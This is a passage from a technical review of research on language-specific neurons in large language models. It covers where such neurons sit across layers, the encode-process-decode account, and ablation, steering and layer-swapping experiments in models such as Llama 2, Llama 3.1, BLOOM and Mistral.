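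A LAPE profile of Mistral would show whether the even count across layers comes from the model or from the selection method. Tang and colleagues must have had the data for such a profile, since they ran LAPE on Mistral to choose which neurons to switch off.

### Newer models and a late cluster only

*Language Arithmetics* applied LAPE to four models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-Nemo (12B) and two sizes of Aya Expanse, a family built for 23 languages. The study used 500 megabytes of text in each of 21 languages, including Tibetan, Maltese and English. In Llama 3.1, the language-specific neurons are concentrated in layers 17 to 28, with a peak at layers 27 and 28. The first 16 layers have only small peaks, around layers 3 and 4 and layers 8 and 9. The other three models have similar distributions.

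In Llama 3.1, as in Llama 2, the layers with the most language-specific neurons vary by language. Neurons for Germanic languages such as Dutch and Swedish are most common around layers 24 to 26, while those for Chinese and Tibetan are concentrated deepest in the network. Chinese comes last in both models, which suggests that this ordering isn't an accident of one training run.

*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Namazifard and Galke, 2025) has the cleanest comparison between old and new models. Namazifard and Galke ran LAPE on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, using the same Wikipedia text for all four, with 100 million tokens each in English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. In Llama 2, the number of language-specific neurons peaked in the late layers, with a smaller peak in the early ones. In the three newer, multilingual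 models, these neurons were only in the upper layers.

This is good evidence that the early cluster depends on the model, because the method, languages and texts were the same. It also confirms the early cluster in Llama 2 with a mostly different set of languages. The Qwen result deserves less weight because the search appears to have covered only a fraction of the hidden units in the model's feed-forward blocks. The study reports 1,004 selected neurons for Qwen2.5 7B, which is 1% of 28 layers times 3,584, the length of the hidden state, but each feed-forward block has 18,944 hidden units.

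Namazifard and Galke used the same entropy method to select "culture neurons", which respond more to texts about one culture than to texts about others. These also sit in the upper layers. On average, 57% of them are not on the list for the matching language, and this subset has a similar but sparser distribution across layers. However, the texts for each culture are tied to its language, so a neuron that just misses the cutoff for German could easily appear as a neuron for German culture. The result is therefore only tentative evidence that specialised neurons of any kind tend to sit in late layers.

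Sarasua and Saralegi (2025), in *Hizkuntzetarako neurona espezifikoak LLMetan?* ("Language-specific neurons in LLMs?"), compared Llama 3.1 8B with Llama-eus, a version trained further on Basque text. They used a million tokens each of Basque, French, Spanish and English. In both models, the number of language-specific neurons per layer starts to rise at layer 16, peaks around layer 29 and drops in the last two or three layers. The extra training reduced the number of Basque neurons by about 17% but left the distribution across layers much the same.

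The peak at layer 29 is probably the same one that *Language Arithmetics* reports at layers 27 and 28. That study numbers layers from 0, so these are the network's 28th and 29th layers.

### Other units and other ways of selecting them

All these results for newer models depend on LAPE, which ranks the neurons of all layers in one list and favours neurons that fire often. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* avoids both problems for one model, Llama 3.2 1B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's output as a sum of a few "features" from a large set, each meant to stand for one thing. The study used a ready-made autoencoder for each of the model's 16 layers, each with about 131,000 features.

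To count as specific to a language, a feature had to be active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the texts in that language. Its activation rate in every other language had to be less than half its rate in that one. Of about two million features, 540 met these criteria, most of them in the middle to late layers.

This rule has no fixed total, so selecting more features in one layer doesn't leave fewer for the others. The autoencoders also allow at most 32 active features per token in every layer, which rules out the large differences in firing rates that complicate neuron counts. The late concentration in Llama 3.2 1B is therefore unlikely to result from a fixed total or from such differences in firing rates. In the same study, the profiles for two sizes of Gemma 2, an earlier Google model, are similar, and the LAPE counts for the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.2 look much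 like the feature counts.

In Llama 3.2, features shared by nine or more of the 15 languages are most common in the early to middle layers, whereas those shared by two to eight are most common in the late layers, like single-language features. The early layers therefore have many features that respond to text in general, but few that prefer one language.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the 2026 study of antonyms, reports language neurons throughout the network, which conflicts more directly with the late pattern. But the study searched for neurons that contribute to the answer in one task, and some of those may fire too rarely to pass LAPE's threshold, so both results can be true.

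Programming languages make a useful comparison because they mostly share one script and many keywords. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* applied a version of LAPE to 11 of them and English. The language-specific neurons, which can be shared by several languages, were mainly in the early layers, but those exclusive to a single programming language tended to be in the late layers. Here the balance between early and late layers depends on whether one counts shared neurons, even with the same model and texts.

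### How many neurons each language has

English has the fewest language-specific neurons in every LAPE count. In Llama 3.1 it has 61, compared with 269 for French, the next lowest of the 21 languages. Tang and colleagues suggest that a model trained mostly on English needs fewer dedicated neurons for it. In BLOOM, where English makes up about 34% of the training data rather than 90%, the gap is much smaller, with 445 neurons for English and 551 for Vietnamese.

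PLND gives the reverse order. Zhao and colleagues conclude that English has the most neurons, based on how neurons overlap between languages in Mistral and Vicuna. The two findings are compatible, because many neurons could matter for English and still fail LAPE's test if they are also active in French or Chinese.

Sarasua and Saralegi go further and propose that the better a model knows a language, the fewer specific neurons it has for it. Their results fit this proposal. Basque had the most specific neurons and English the fewest, and the number of Basque neurons fell after more training on Basque. The numbers for French, Spanish and English rose at the same time, but LAPE selects a fixed number of neurons overall, so when one language has fewer, the others tend to have more.

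BLOOM is a problem for this rule. Vietnamese makes up 3% of its training data and has 551 neurons, fewer than French (14% of the data, 680 neurons) or Spanish (12%, 918). Indonesian makes up 1.4% and has 2,823. Any relationship between neuron count and the amount of training data is loose, and something else must set Indonesian apart.

*Language Arithmetics* reports that languages in non-Latin scripts have more neurons. This is true for its main setting, which selects 1% of all neurons. But the appendix also has counts for a 5% selection, and there the difference disappears in Llama 3.1:

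| Languages in Llama 3.1 8B | Average count, 1% selected | Average count, 5% selected |
|---|---|---|
| Seven in non-Latin scripts | 706 | 2,629 |
| Thirteen in Latin script, without English | 390 | 2,793 |
| English | 61 | 151 |

In Mistral-Nemo, languages with non-Latin scripts average 2.4 times as many neurons as Latin-script languages in the 1% selection, but 1.1 times as many in the 5% selection. Shared neurons probably explain part of this drop. In the 1% selection for Llama 3.1, Swedish has 420 neurons and Danish has 431, and the 290 they share are counted for both languages. A broader selection includes more shared neurons, which raises the average for a group with several closely related languages.

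There are other exceptions. At 1%, Maltese has 617 neurons in Llama 3.1 and Russian only 394. In Llama 2 70B, Chinese and Japanese each have fewer neurons than French, Spanish or Indonesian. A more careful claim is that the most selective neurons in newer models tend to belong to languages with their own script.

In Llama 2, the average language-specific neuron belongs to slightly more languages in larger models. When LAPE selects 1% of the neurons, the average is 1.43 languages in the 7B model, 1.49 in the 13B model and 1.51 in the 70B model. These figures, from the appendix of Tang and colleagues' paper, don't support their remark that neurons in larger models tend to specialise in one language rather than two or more.

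### Which parts of the pattern replicate

| Model | Study | Method and units | Early cluster | Late cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 13B, 70B | Tang and colleagues, 2024 | LAPE, feed-forward neurons | Yes, one or two layers | Yes |
| BLOOM 7B | Tang and colleagues, 2024 | LAPE, feed-forward neurons | No | Yes |
| XGLM (three sizes), BLOOM up to 3B | Kojima and colleagues, 2024 | Average precision, attention and feed-forward units | Yes, except German in BLOOM | Yes |
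| Llama 2 7B, 13B | Kojima and colleagues, 2024 | Average precision, attention and feed-forward units | Depends on the language | Yes |
| Mistral 7B | Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | PLND, attention units | More than in the middle | More than in the middle |
| Mistral 7B | Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | PLND, feed-forward units | No, level throughout | No, level throughout |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-Nemo, Aya Expanse 8B and 32B | *Language Arithmetics*, 2025 | LAPE, feed-forward neurons | No, small bumps | Yes |
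| Llama 2 7B | Namazifard and Galke, 2025 | LAPE, feed-forward neurons | Yes, the smaller peak | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B | Namazifard and Galke, 2025 | LAPE, feed-forward neurons | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its Basque version | Sarasua and Saralegi, 2025 | LAPE, feed-forward neurons | None reported | Yes, with a drop at the very end |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B | *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts*, 2025 | Autoencoder features | No | Yes, from the middle on |
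| SmolLM3 3B | Distribution-aware study, 2026 | LAPE and overlap of gate values | Weak | Yes |

The late cluster replicates very well. It appears in every LAPE profile, in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and in studies of 4 to 21 languages. It also appears with average precision and with autoencoder features. The one clear exception is PLND's feed-forward count for Mistral, which stays level across layers. The cluster's exact position varies more between models. In BLOOM the counts keep rising to the last layer, while in Llama 3.1 they peak a few layers before it.

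The evidence for newer models is narrower than the number of papers suggests. Three of the studies in the table used LAPE on Llama 3.1 8B, as did *CLaS-Bench* and the distribution-aware study. Their agreement shows that the result is reliable for this model, but it is weak evidence about other models.

Two groups using LAPE found the early cluster in Llama 2, but the method shows little sign of it in other models. These include BLOOM, which came out in 2022, a year before Llama 2. That conflicts with *Language Arithmetics*, which describes the pattern as a difference between old and new models.

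Namazifard and Galke instead contrast Llama 2, which they treat as monolingual, with multilingual models. This fits BLOOM better, but it groups BLOOM, with two-thirds of its training data in languages other than English, with Llama 3.1, which has about 5%. XGLM also fits poorly, because it is multilingual by design but has an early cluster under average precision. LAPE was not run on XGLM in any of these studies, so it is unclear whether the model or the method is responsible. Differences between tokenizers may also be responsible.

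The claim that few of these neurons lie in the middle also needs correcting. Llama 2 has the fewest right after the early cluster, in the third and fourth layers of the 7B model, and its counts are already rising well before the final layers. In BLOOM and Llama 3.1, the low counts begin at or near the first layer. Most of the models in the table are better described as having a nearly empty first half followed by a rise than as U-shaped.

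## The encode, process and decode explanation and tests that switch neurons off

According to the three-stage explanation, early layers encode every language into a shared representation, middle layers process it, and late layers decode the result into words. Language-specific neurons would then cluster in the first and last layers because only those layers have to treat languages such as French and Japanese differently.

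### One question in three stages

Suppose someone asks a model "De quelle couleur est la neige ?" (what colour is snow?), and the model has written "Elle est" (it is) so far. If the explanation is right, the next word comes about like this:

1. Encoding: the early layers join the tokens of "neige" and shift the hidden state towards the one that "snow" would produce. Neurons that fire mostly on French do part of this work.
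2. Processing: attention combines "snow" and "colour" at the last position, and feed-forward neurons add the idea of white. The same neurons would fire for the question in English or Japanese.
3. Decoding: the late layers raise the score of "blanche" above the scores of "white" and 白. This again takes neurons that fire mostly on French.

The decoding step needs two facts that aren't part of the idea of white. The answer has to be in French, and "neige" is feminine, so the form is "blanche" rather than "blanc". Both facts must pass through the middle layers, which fits Martins and Dunn's finding that language stays identifiable throughout a small Llama model.

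The three stages also do not fully explain the neuron counts, because encoding produces an early cluster only if the model does it with neurons that fire mostly in one language. A neuron that shifts French, Italian and Dutch text towards the shared representation would also help with encoding, but no selection method would classify it as French-specific.

### Three versions and their predictions

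The 2024 papers describe the shared representation differently. Tang and colleagues place it near the model's dominant language, which is English in Llama 2. They base this partly on how similarly each layer represents translations of the same text. They think the late layers need extra neurons to map meanings onto each language's vocabulary.

Kojima and colleagues describe it as language-independent meaning. They take the idea from Benjamin Muller and colleagues' 2021 study of encoder models such as multilingual BERT, which process text but don't generate it. According to that study, the lower layers align the languages and the higher layers handle the task. Kojima and colleagues add a decoding stage because their models have to produce words. Their case for an encoding stage therefore rests largely on an analogy with a different kind of model.

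In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the model converts the question into English and reasons in English using attention, while the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers supply knowledge in many languages. Another language can fill the role of English, as they found with Chinese in Chinese Llama, which had extra training on Chinese.

The papers don't spell out all the predictions that follow from these versions, but one can derive them:

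| Version | Layer counts | Switching neurons off | Steering the output language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues: shared space near the dominant language | Early and late clusters, but few neurons for the dominant language | Removing early neurons harms understanding of one language, removing late ones harms writing in it | Late neurons should be enough |
| Kojima and colleagues: language-independent meaning | Early and late clusters for every language, including the dominant one | The same, with English as vulnerable as other languages | Late neurons should be enough |
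| Zhao and colleagues: reasoning in English, knowledge in many languages | Two clusters for attention, a level count for feed-forward neurons | Removing middle attention neurons harms every language, removing middle feed-forward neurons harms knowledge in one | Late neurons should be enough |

English is the best test of the first two versions. If the shared space is close to English, English text needs little encoding, while a neutral space would require as much encoding for English as for French. The LAPE count for the largest Llama 2 supports a space close to English, since far fewer neurons are specific to English than to any other language. Kojima and colleagues' counts can't distinguish the two versions because their method selects the same number of neurons for every language.

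### Removing neurons one stage at a time

Of the three groups, only Zhao and colleagues removed neurons from one stage at a time. They used PLND on Vicuna and Mistral, which both have 32 layers. Vicuna has eight early layers and two late ones, and Mistral has six and three.

They removed the German, Chinese or Spanish neurons from one stage, then tested the model in that language and in English. The test was XQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

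| Neurons removed | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, other languages | Mistral, English | Mistral, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 53.9 | 57.1 | 55.6 |
| Early | 56.5 | 46.0 | 56.2 | 48.3 |
| Middle | 40.9 | 38.6 | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| Late | 57.9 | 52.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 |

The result for the early layers is what the explanation predicts. Removing neurons there lowers scores in the other languages by 7.9 points in Vicuna and 7.4 in Mistral, while English scores drop by a point or less. Removing random neurons from the same layers has almost no effect.

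In Vicuna's middle layers, the selected neurons are hardly language-specific. Zhao and colleagues report that removing them lowers the English score by 15.9 points and the other languages' scores by 15.3 (the English scores in the table give a drop of 16.6). Most of the damage comes from removing the Spanish set, which lowers the English score from 57.5 to 29.5. PLND can select neurons needed for every language because it doesn't compare languages.

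Mistral's middle layers behave differently. Switching off neurons there lowers the English score by 3.9 points and the other languages' by 8.7, slightly more than they lose when the early neurons are switched off. So some of Mistral's middle neurons seem to matter more for particular languages. This doesn't fit a simple three-stage account well, although Zhao and colleagues' version allows for it through the feed-forward blocks.

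They tested that idea on X-CSQA, a set of commonsense questions. Removing middle-layer feed-forward neurons lowered scores in the other languages by 2.0 points in Vicuna and 2.4 in Mistral, and in English by 0.3 or less. This fits the idea, but the effect is small. When they removed middle-layer attention neurons instead, English scores fell more than scores in the languages those neurons supposedly served (24.1 points versus 9.2 in Vicuna, and 10.1 versus 8.6 in Mistral).

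Results on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages, show why random controls matter. Removing language-specific neurons from Mistral's middle layers lowered its English score by 7.8 points, but removing random neurons from those layers lowered it by 6.8. Nearly all the harm to English could therefore come from any disturbance to the middle layers. For the other languages, removing language-specific neurons did much more damage than removing random ones (7.9 points against 2.3).

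Removing the selected neurons from both ends lowered scores in the other languages by 4.9 points in Vicuna and 8.2 in Mistral, and in English by about 2 points in each model. This again fits the idea that the ends serve particular languages, but we can't tell which end is responsible because the test removed neurons from both together.

### What the choice of borders does to these results

Zhao and colleagues tuned the borders between stages on Chinese XQuAD, then reported results on the same test for three languages, including Chinese. Without Chinese, removing early neurons still lowers the average score by 6.4 points in both models, which is less than the headline figures.

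Their trials with different borders are more revealing. This is how much the Chinese score changed when they removed Chinese neurons from different numbers of early layers:

| Layers affected | Vicuna | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| First 4 | −1.6 | −2.5 |
| First 6 | −0.4 | −9.4 |
| First 8 | −10.6 | −11.7 |

In Vicuna, almost all the damage appears only when the removal extends to layers 7 and 8. But in the 7B Llama 2, on which Vicuna is based, the early cluster that LAPE finds is almost entirely in the first two layers. Zhao and colleagues' most cited result therefore provides little evidence about whether that cluster matters. It still could, because the two methods select different neurons. A much more direct test would be to remove only the LAPE neurons in the first two layers of Llama 2 and then measure comprehension.

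The late border causes a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues removed late neurons and asked the models for one-sentence summaries of news articles. The score, which measures overlap with a reference summary and normally averages about 26, fell in the other languages by only 1.1 points in Vicuna and 1.5 in Mistral. Removing the language-specific neurons from every layer reduced it to below 0.4.

This is weak evidence that late neurons matter little for writing, because Vicuna's late stage is only two layers. The late cluster in the 7B Llama 2 is much wider, and most of it falls inside what Zhao and colleagues call the middle. A test of the decoding stage should remove the whole late cluster, perhaps everything from layer 17 on, and leave the earlier layers intact. It should also use a writing task to set the border between stages, since XQuAD mostly tests reading and its answers are short.

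### Changing neurons in every layer at once

Most other interventions change the selected neurons in whichever layers they occur. Tang and colleagues ablated neurons this way, which mainly harmed the targeted language. They had GPT-4 grade the largest Llama 2 model's answers to open questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Removing the Chinese neurons lowered the grade for Chinese from 4.30 to 2.46, while removing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18.

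These neurons clearly matter, but the result would look the same if they were scattered evenly through the network. It also doesn't show whether the model failed to understand Chinese or failed to write it. The separation between languages is imperfect too, since removing the Spanish neurons lowered the French grade to 2.57, almost as far as removing the French neurons did (2.50).

Tang and colleagues also steered the model by raising neurons to their average activation for the target language. Llama 2 answered Indonesian questions in Indonesian 40% of the time without steering and 99% with it, and its content grade rose slightly, from 4.16 to 4.28. For Vietnamese, the share rose from 60% to 97%, while the content grade fell slightly. The output language can therefore change without much effect on content, as a separate decoding stage would allow. But they raised neurons in both early and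 late layers, so we don't know whether raising the late ones alone would have been enough.

Kojima and colleagues fixed their 2,000 selected units at values typical for a target language and let the models write without a prompt. Averaged over six languages, the share of texts in the target language rose from 9 to 88% in the smallest XGLM and from 12 to 93% in the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM. In the 7B Llama 2, it rose only from 15 to 36%.

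Llama 2 responded better when it had something to translate. Given an English sentence and told to translate it into "a target language", it almost never produced German. Holding its German units at fixed values raised the share of German output to 66% and greatly improved the translations. XGLM and BLOOM often switched language without translating. With its German units fixed, XGLM tended to write the word "Deutsch".

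Naming the language in the prompt mostly cancelled the effect. When the prompt asked Llama 2 for German, fixing another language's neurons changed the output language in at most 3% of cases. Kojima and colleagues suggest that the instruction activates German neurons that offset the intervention. The exception was Japanese. When the prompt asked for it, fixing the Chinese neurons produced Chinese 96% of the time. Chinese and Japanese share more neurons than other language pairs in this model.

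*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) comes closer to testing where steering works by amplifying these neurons one layer at a time in the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B and scoring how far the output shifted towards the target language. The effect was strongest at layer 19 and weakest at layer 10, with a smaller rise in the first few layers.

This fits a decoding stage in the later layers. But amplifying neurons there may have a larger effect simply because those layers have more language-specific neurons. Amplifying the same number of neurons in every layer would distinguish the two explanations. Amplifying early neurons also has an effect, even though they shouldn't determine the output language directly. Perhaps it makes the model treat the input as French and therefore reply in French.

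### Training whole layers

Experiments on whole layers avoid the problem of choosing neurons. Salim, Ku and Pao (2026) ran the clearest of these in *Positional Cognitive Specialization*. They taught the 7B Llama 2 Javanese and Sundanese using 52,000 translated instructions. They trained only the first layers, only the last layers, or both, and froze the rest. They varied the number of trained layers in steps of two or four.

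Training about ten of the last layers let the model translate single words from known languages into Javanese or Sundanese with high accuracy, while training the first ten gave no improvement. For translation in the other direction, training the first layers quickly brought accuracy close to that of full training. Training the last layers barely helped until the trained region extended to the first layers.

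This is good evidence that early layers matter for understanding a language and late layers for writing it. But the contrast may be partly due to the embedding and unembedding matrices, because Salim and colleagues trained the embedding along with the first layers and the unembedding along with the last. A model with a frozen unembedding might struggle to write Javanese no matter how many early layers one trains.

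They also varied which eight layers they trained. Training only the first four and last four gave results on later tasks within 2 to 3% of those from training the whole model. Word translation got worse as the trained layers moved inwards, and training the eight central layers left it about as poor as in an untrained copy. Learning a new language apparently requires little change to the middle layers, as long as the model already knows related concepts from other languages.

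The same study shows that neuron counts can be a poor guide to which layers to train. When Salim and colleagues chose layers by the number of language-specific neurons that Tang and colleagues had found in them, training worked poorly because most of the chosen layers were late ones. The early cluster is so narrow that this method can select at most two early layers before it reaches the late cluster. The early layers that matter for learning to read a language extend beyond the early cluster.

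This kind of result might not be unique to language. Salim and colleagues cite work on image models in which the best layers to retrain depended on how the data had changed. Any deep network might plausibly handle new kinds of input in its first layers and new kinds of output in its last layers. That would still be encoding and decoding, but it wouldn't require language-neutral middle layers.

*LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested the late layers of two other models, Qwen3 32B and BLOOM 7B, by measuring how often the models answered in the requested language. With instructions in English and questions in another language, Qwen3 did so for only 8% of questions on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Training just the final layers, which hold 3 to 5% of the parameters, raised this to over 98% across six languages, about as high as training the full model did.

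Tamo and colleagues report no loss of accuracy on the tasks. That is informative for Qwen3, but BLOOM had little accuracy to lose, since it solved under 1% of the maths problems before training. The Qwen3 result shows that changing the final layers is enough to control the output language, but not that a model without this training relies only on those layers to choose it.

### Swapping layers between two models

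In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems in English, and others on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese. They then replaced the first few and last few layers of the maths copy with those of a language copy. If the first and last layers handle language and the middle layers handle reasoning, the combined model should do better at maths in that language than either copy alone.

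These are the average scores on MGSM, in per cent, with the default choice of layers:

| Language | Original model | Language copy | Maths copy | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 22.7 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.5 |

The combination worked for Swahili and Telugu, but did slightly worse than the maths copy in Bengali and clearly worse in Japanese. Bandarkar and colleagues think that their Japanese copies were weak and that the method helps most with languages the model knows poorly. Either explanation could be true, but four languages are too few to tell.

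The experiment gives more evidence about the early layers than the late ones. The method also worked without taking any late layers whole from the language copy. Since MGSM answers are numbers, the score depends much more on understanding the question than on writing good Swahili.

Bandarkar and colleagues also reset the first five and last two layers of the maths copy to their original values, and the copy kept its maths gains. But training on maths had left the first 16 layers largely unchanged, so resetting five of them removed very little. The result is therefore not strong evidence that the first and last layers don't contribute to reasoning.

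Training on a new language mostly changed the attention weights, especially in the first and last couple of layers. The feed-forward weights stayed below the threshold for a notable change until the last few layers. If Llama 3.1 adapts to a new input language mainly through attention, counting feed-forward neurons would miss most of that adaptation. This could help explain why Llama 3.1 has a late cluster but no clear early one, though a short round of extra training may not resemble how the model first learned its languages.

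In a follow-up, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, Bandarkar and Peng (2025) used four models, including Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse. Training every layer on English maths raised the average English score from 78.4% to 80.1%. With the first eight and last four layers frozen, the score still reached 79.8%. Training only those twelve layers gave 78.2%.

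The middle layers therefore account for nearly all of the gain, as the explanation predicts, but the whole gain is only 1.7 points. Layer swapping scored 21.5% on maths in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, compared with 20.4% for a model trained on both kinds of data together. Bandarkar and Peng found the differences between training methods statistically significant. These differences support a modest division of labour between layers.

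### Encoding without language-specific neurons

*Language Arithmetics* found only a late cluster in many newer models, which seems to conflict with the idea that early layers encode. Tezuka and Inoue (2025) offer a plausible answer in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*. They looked for neurons that move hidden states into or out of a shared space, whether or not those neurons prefer one language.

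They first estimated the centre $C$ of the space they were interested in. For the shared space, this was the average hidden state over English sentences and their translations. For a language's own space, it was the average over sentences in that language. They then scored each neuron $u$ by how much closer its output moves the hidden state to that centre:

$$\text{Score}_u = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\cos(h_k + n_{u,k}w_u,\; C) - \cos(h_k,\; C)\Big]$$

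Here $h_k$ is the hidden state for sentence $k$ just before the feed-forward block, and $n_{u,k}w_u$ is what the neuron adds to it. The cosine measures similarity and is 1 when two vectors point the same way. A positive score means the neuron pushes the state towards the centre.

Tezuka and Inoue searched layers 1 to 20 for neurons that move states into the shared space, and layers 21 to 32 for neurons that move them out. They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in each group. They then measured how strongly each neuron's activation depends on whether the text is in the target language, on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted values above 0.1 as a correlation. The last row below shows what happened to Llama 3 8B's answers to factual questions when they switched off the neurons that move states into the shared space. It covers only questions the model had originally answered fairly well, with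 average scores of about 0.65 out of 1.

| Llama 3 8B | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inward neurons, dependence on language | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Outward neurons, dependence on language | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Change in answer score without inward neurons | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.49 |

The outward neurons depend on language, but the inward ones mostly don't, except in Japanese. Tezuka and Inoue explain that all languages move towards the same place on the way in, so they can use many of the same neurons, but each moves towards a different place on the way out. For example, Dutch and Italian share about 75% of the inward neurons found for either language, but only 51% of the outward ones.

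This neatly reconciles three-stage processing with a late cluster alone. It also weakens the link between the explanation and the original U-shape, because it means an encoding stage doesn't have to produce an early cluster.

The ablation results are harder to interpret. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers lowered scores by at most 0.04, so the inward neurons do matter. But scores fell most for Dutch and Italian, whose hidden states are already close to English ones. If the damage came from keeping hidden states out of an English-like space, Japanese and Korean scores would be expected to fall more. The inward neurons may do general work that has little to do with translation. The search also extended to layer 20 of 32, and many of the neurons it found are in the middle layers.

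Tezuka and Inoue add that languages close to English, such as Dutch and Italian, have fewer language-specific neurons in the early layers because they need less encoding. The counts for Llama 2 don't fit this, since French has more language-specific neurons than the average language in the first layer of the 7B model. French is fairly close to English, so distance from English can't be the main reason Llama 2 has so many of these neurons in its early layers.

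## Tokenizer and script explanations of the early cluster

The first layers of a model have little information beyond individual tokens, and French and Japanese text consist of different tokens. A neuron that fires on a handful of common Japanese characters therefore looks specific to Japanese, even if it doesn't help convert Japanese into a representation shared across languages. If most neurons in the early cluster are like this, the cluster reflects how the tokenizer splits text more than how the model represents its meaning.

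### How a token detector can look like a language detector

Llama 2 can represent 花 as the byte tokens E8, 8A and B1. In UTF-8, the standard way to store text as bytes, E8 begins 4,096 characters, all of them Chinese. A neuron that fires on the E8 token would fire in Chinese and in Japanese, which uses many of the same characters, but not in French or Vietnamese.

LAPE would still reject this neuron, because E8 can't make up more than a third of a text and the threshold in the largest Llama 2 is 0.515. A token detector could pass in Hindi, though. Each letter of its script, Devanagari, takes three bytes. The first is always E0 and the second is A4 or A5. If a tokenizer had no Hindi tokens and spelled every letter in bytes, E0, A4 and A5 would make up about two-thirds of a Hindi text, ignoring spaces and punctuation. A neuron that fires on these three bytes would pass the threshold, and it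 would hardly ever fire in French or Russian.

With a large vocabulary, the same text consists of thousands of different tokens, most of them rare. To fire on half of the text, a neuron would have to respond to many of them. A small vocabulary therefore makes it easier for a token detector to count as language-specific. This follows from LAPE's rules, although real tokenizers fall between the two extremes.

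Neurons can detect tokens even before training. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) searched for neurons that detect concepts such as "earthquake" at several stages in the training of the smallest BLOOM model, which has 24 layers. They used average precision, as Kojima and colleagues did for languages, to score how well each feed-forward neuron separates sentences that contain the concept from sentences that don't, and kept the best 500 neurons for each concept and language. Before training, when the weights were still random, the first layer had the highest concentration of these neurons.

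Riemenschneider and Frank think the result arises because sentences about earthquakes share certain words, which a random network can detect without any training. Languages differ in their tokens at least as consistently as topics do, so an untrained model's best language detectors would probably be in the first layer too.

By step 100,000 of BLOOM's training, the distribution of concept neurons across layers had changed, with a low point at layer 10 and two peaks in later layers. After 1,000 steps, a probe could identify the language from a single token's hidden state about equally well in every layer, but after 400,000 steps its accuracy in the first layer was only 57%. This fits the LAPE counts for BLOOM 7B, which show no early cluster. If Llama 2 also started out with token detectors in its first layers, it is unclear why so many of them remained after training.

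### Joining the pieces of a word

Tokenizers often split a word into pieces, and the model has to work out which word they form. Researchers call this detokenization. It happens mostly in the early layers, so it could explain why those layers have neurons that respond to one language's tokens.

The model first has to find the pieces that belong together. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 does this by examining its weights, without running it on any text. Each attention head gives every earlier token a score, which determines how much the current token draws on it. They split the scores in the first layer into six terms, some of which depend on where the tokens are and some on which tokens they are. For a pair of tokens, the term that ignores position is

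$$T_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of the current token, $e_j$ is the embedding of the earlier one, $W$ combines the head's query and key weights, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are scaling factors. If the current token is "iens", two of the heads give their highest score to "sap", which makes "sapiens". For "tarian", the top token in one head is "Liber". The purely positional terms favour tokens that are close by. Added together, the terms direct attention to a nearby token that often forms a word with the current one.

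Only some heads specialise in this. Kamoda and colleagues measured how well each head's term separates pairs that belong together from other pairs. The best head scored 0.88, where 0.5 is chance, but four of the twelve scored below 0.5.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced what happens next, mainly in Llama 2 7B. They took 8,933 English words that the model has as single tokens and split each one artificially. Near the end of the network, they compared the hidden state at the last piece with that of the unsplit word. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "poor", split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or".

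To find the components responsible, Busigin and Pinter copied one component's output from the run on "poor" into the run on "error" and measured how far the final state moved towards "poor". Both words end in the same piece, so any difference must come from the first piece, through attention. Copying the second layer's attention output ("Layer 1" in the paper, which counts from zero) closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. Copying from the first layer had no effect.

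They then used pairs such as "folder" and "food", which share their first piece, "fo". Copying the second layer's attention output now closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of its feed-forward block closed 53%. The process therefore has two steps:

1. Attention carries a weak signal about the first piece to the position of the last piece.
2. The feed-forward block combines that signal with the last piece to form a representation of the whole word.

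In longer words, the middle pieces also pass the signal along. Two-piece words were largely complete by the third layer and six-piece words by the seventh. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested, within the first 6 to 30% of layers.

This gives good reason to think that the early cluster in Llama 2 7B consists largely of token detectors. Most of the cluster is in the first layer. If that layer hardly begins to join pieces, its feed-forward neurons must work mainly with the token at their own position. A neuron there that is more active on French text probably is so because it responds to tokens common in French.

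The timing fits less well for long words. Words split into six pieces need about seven layers, but the early cluster ends after the second layer. LAPE's threshold may explain this, because a neuron that detects a whole word fires too rarely to pass it.

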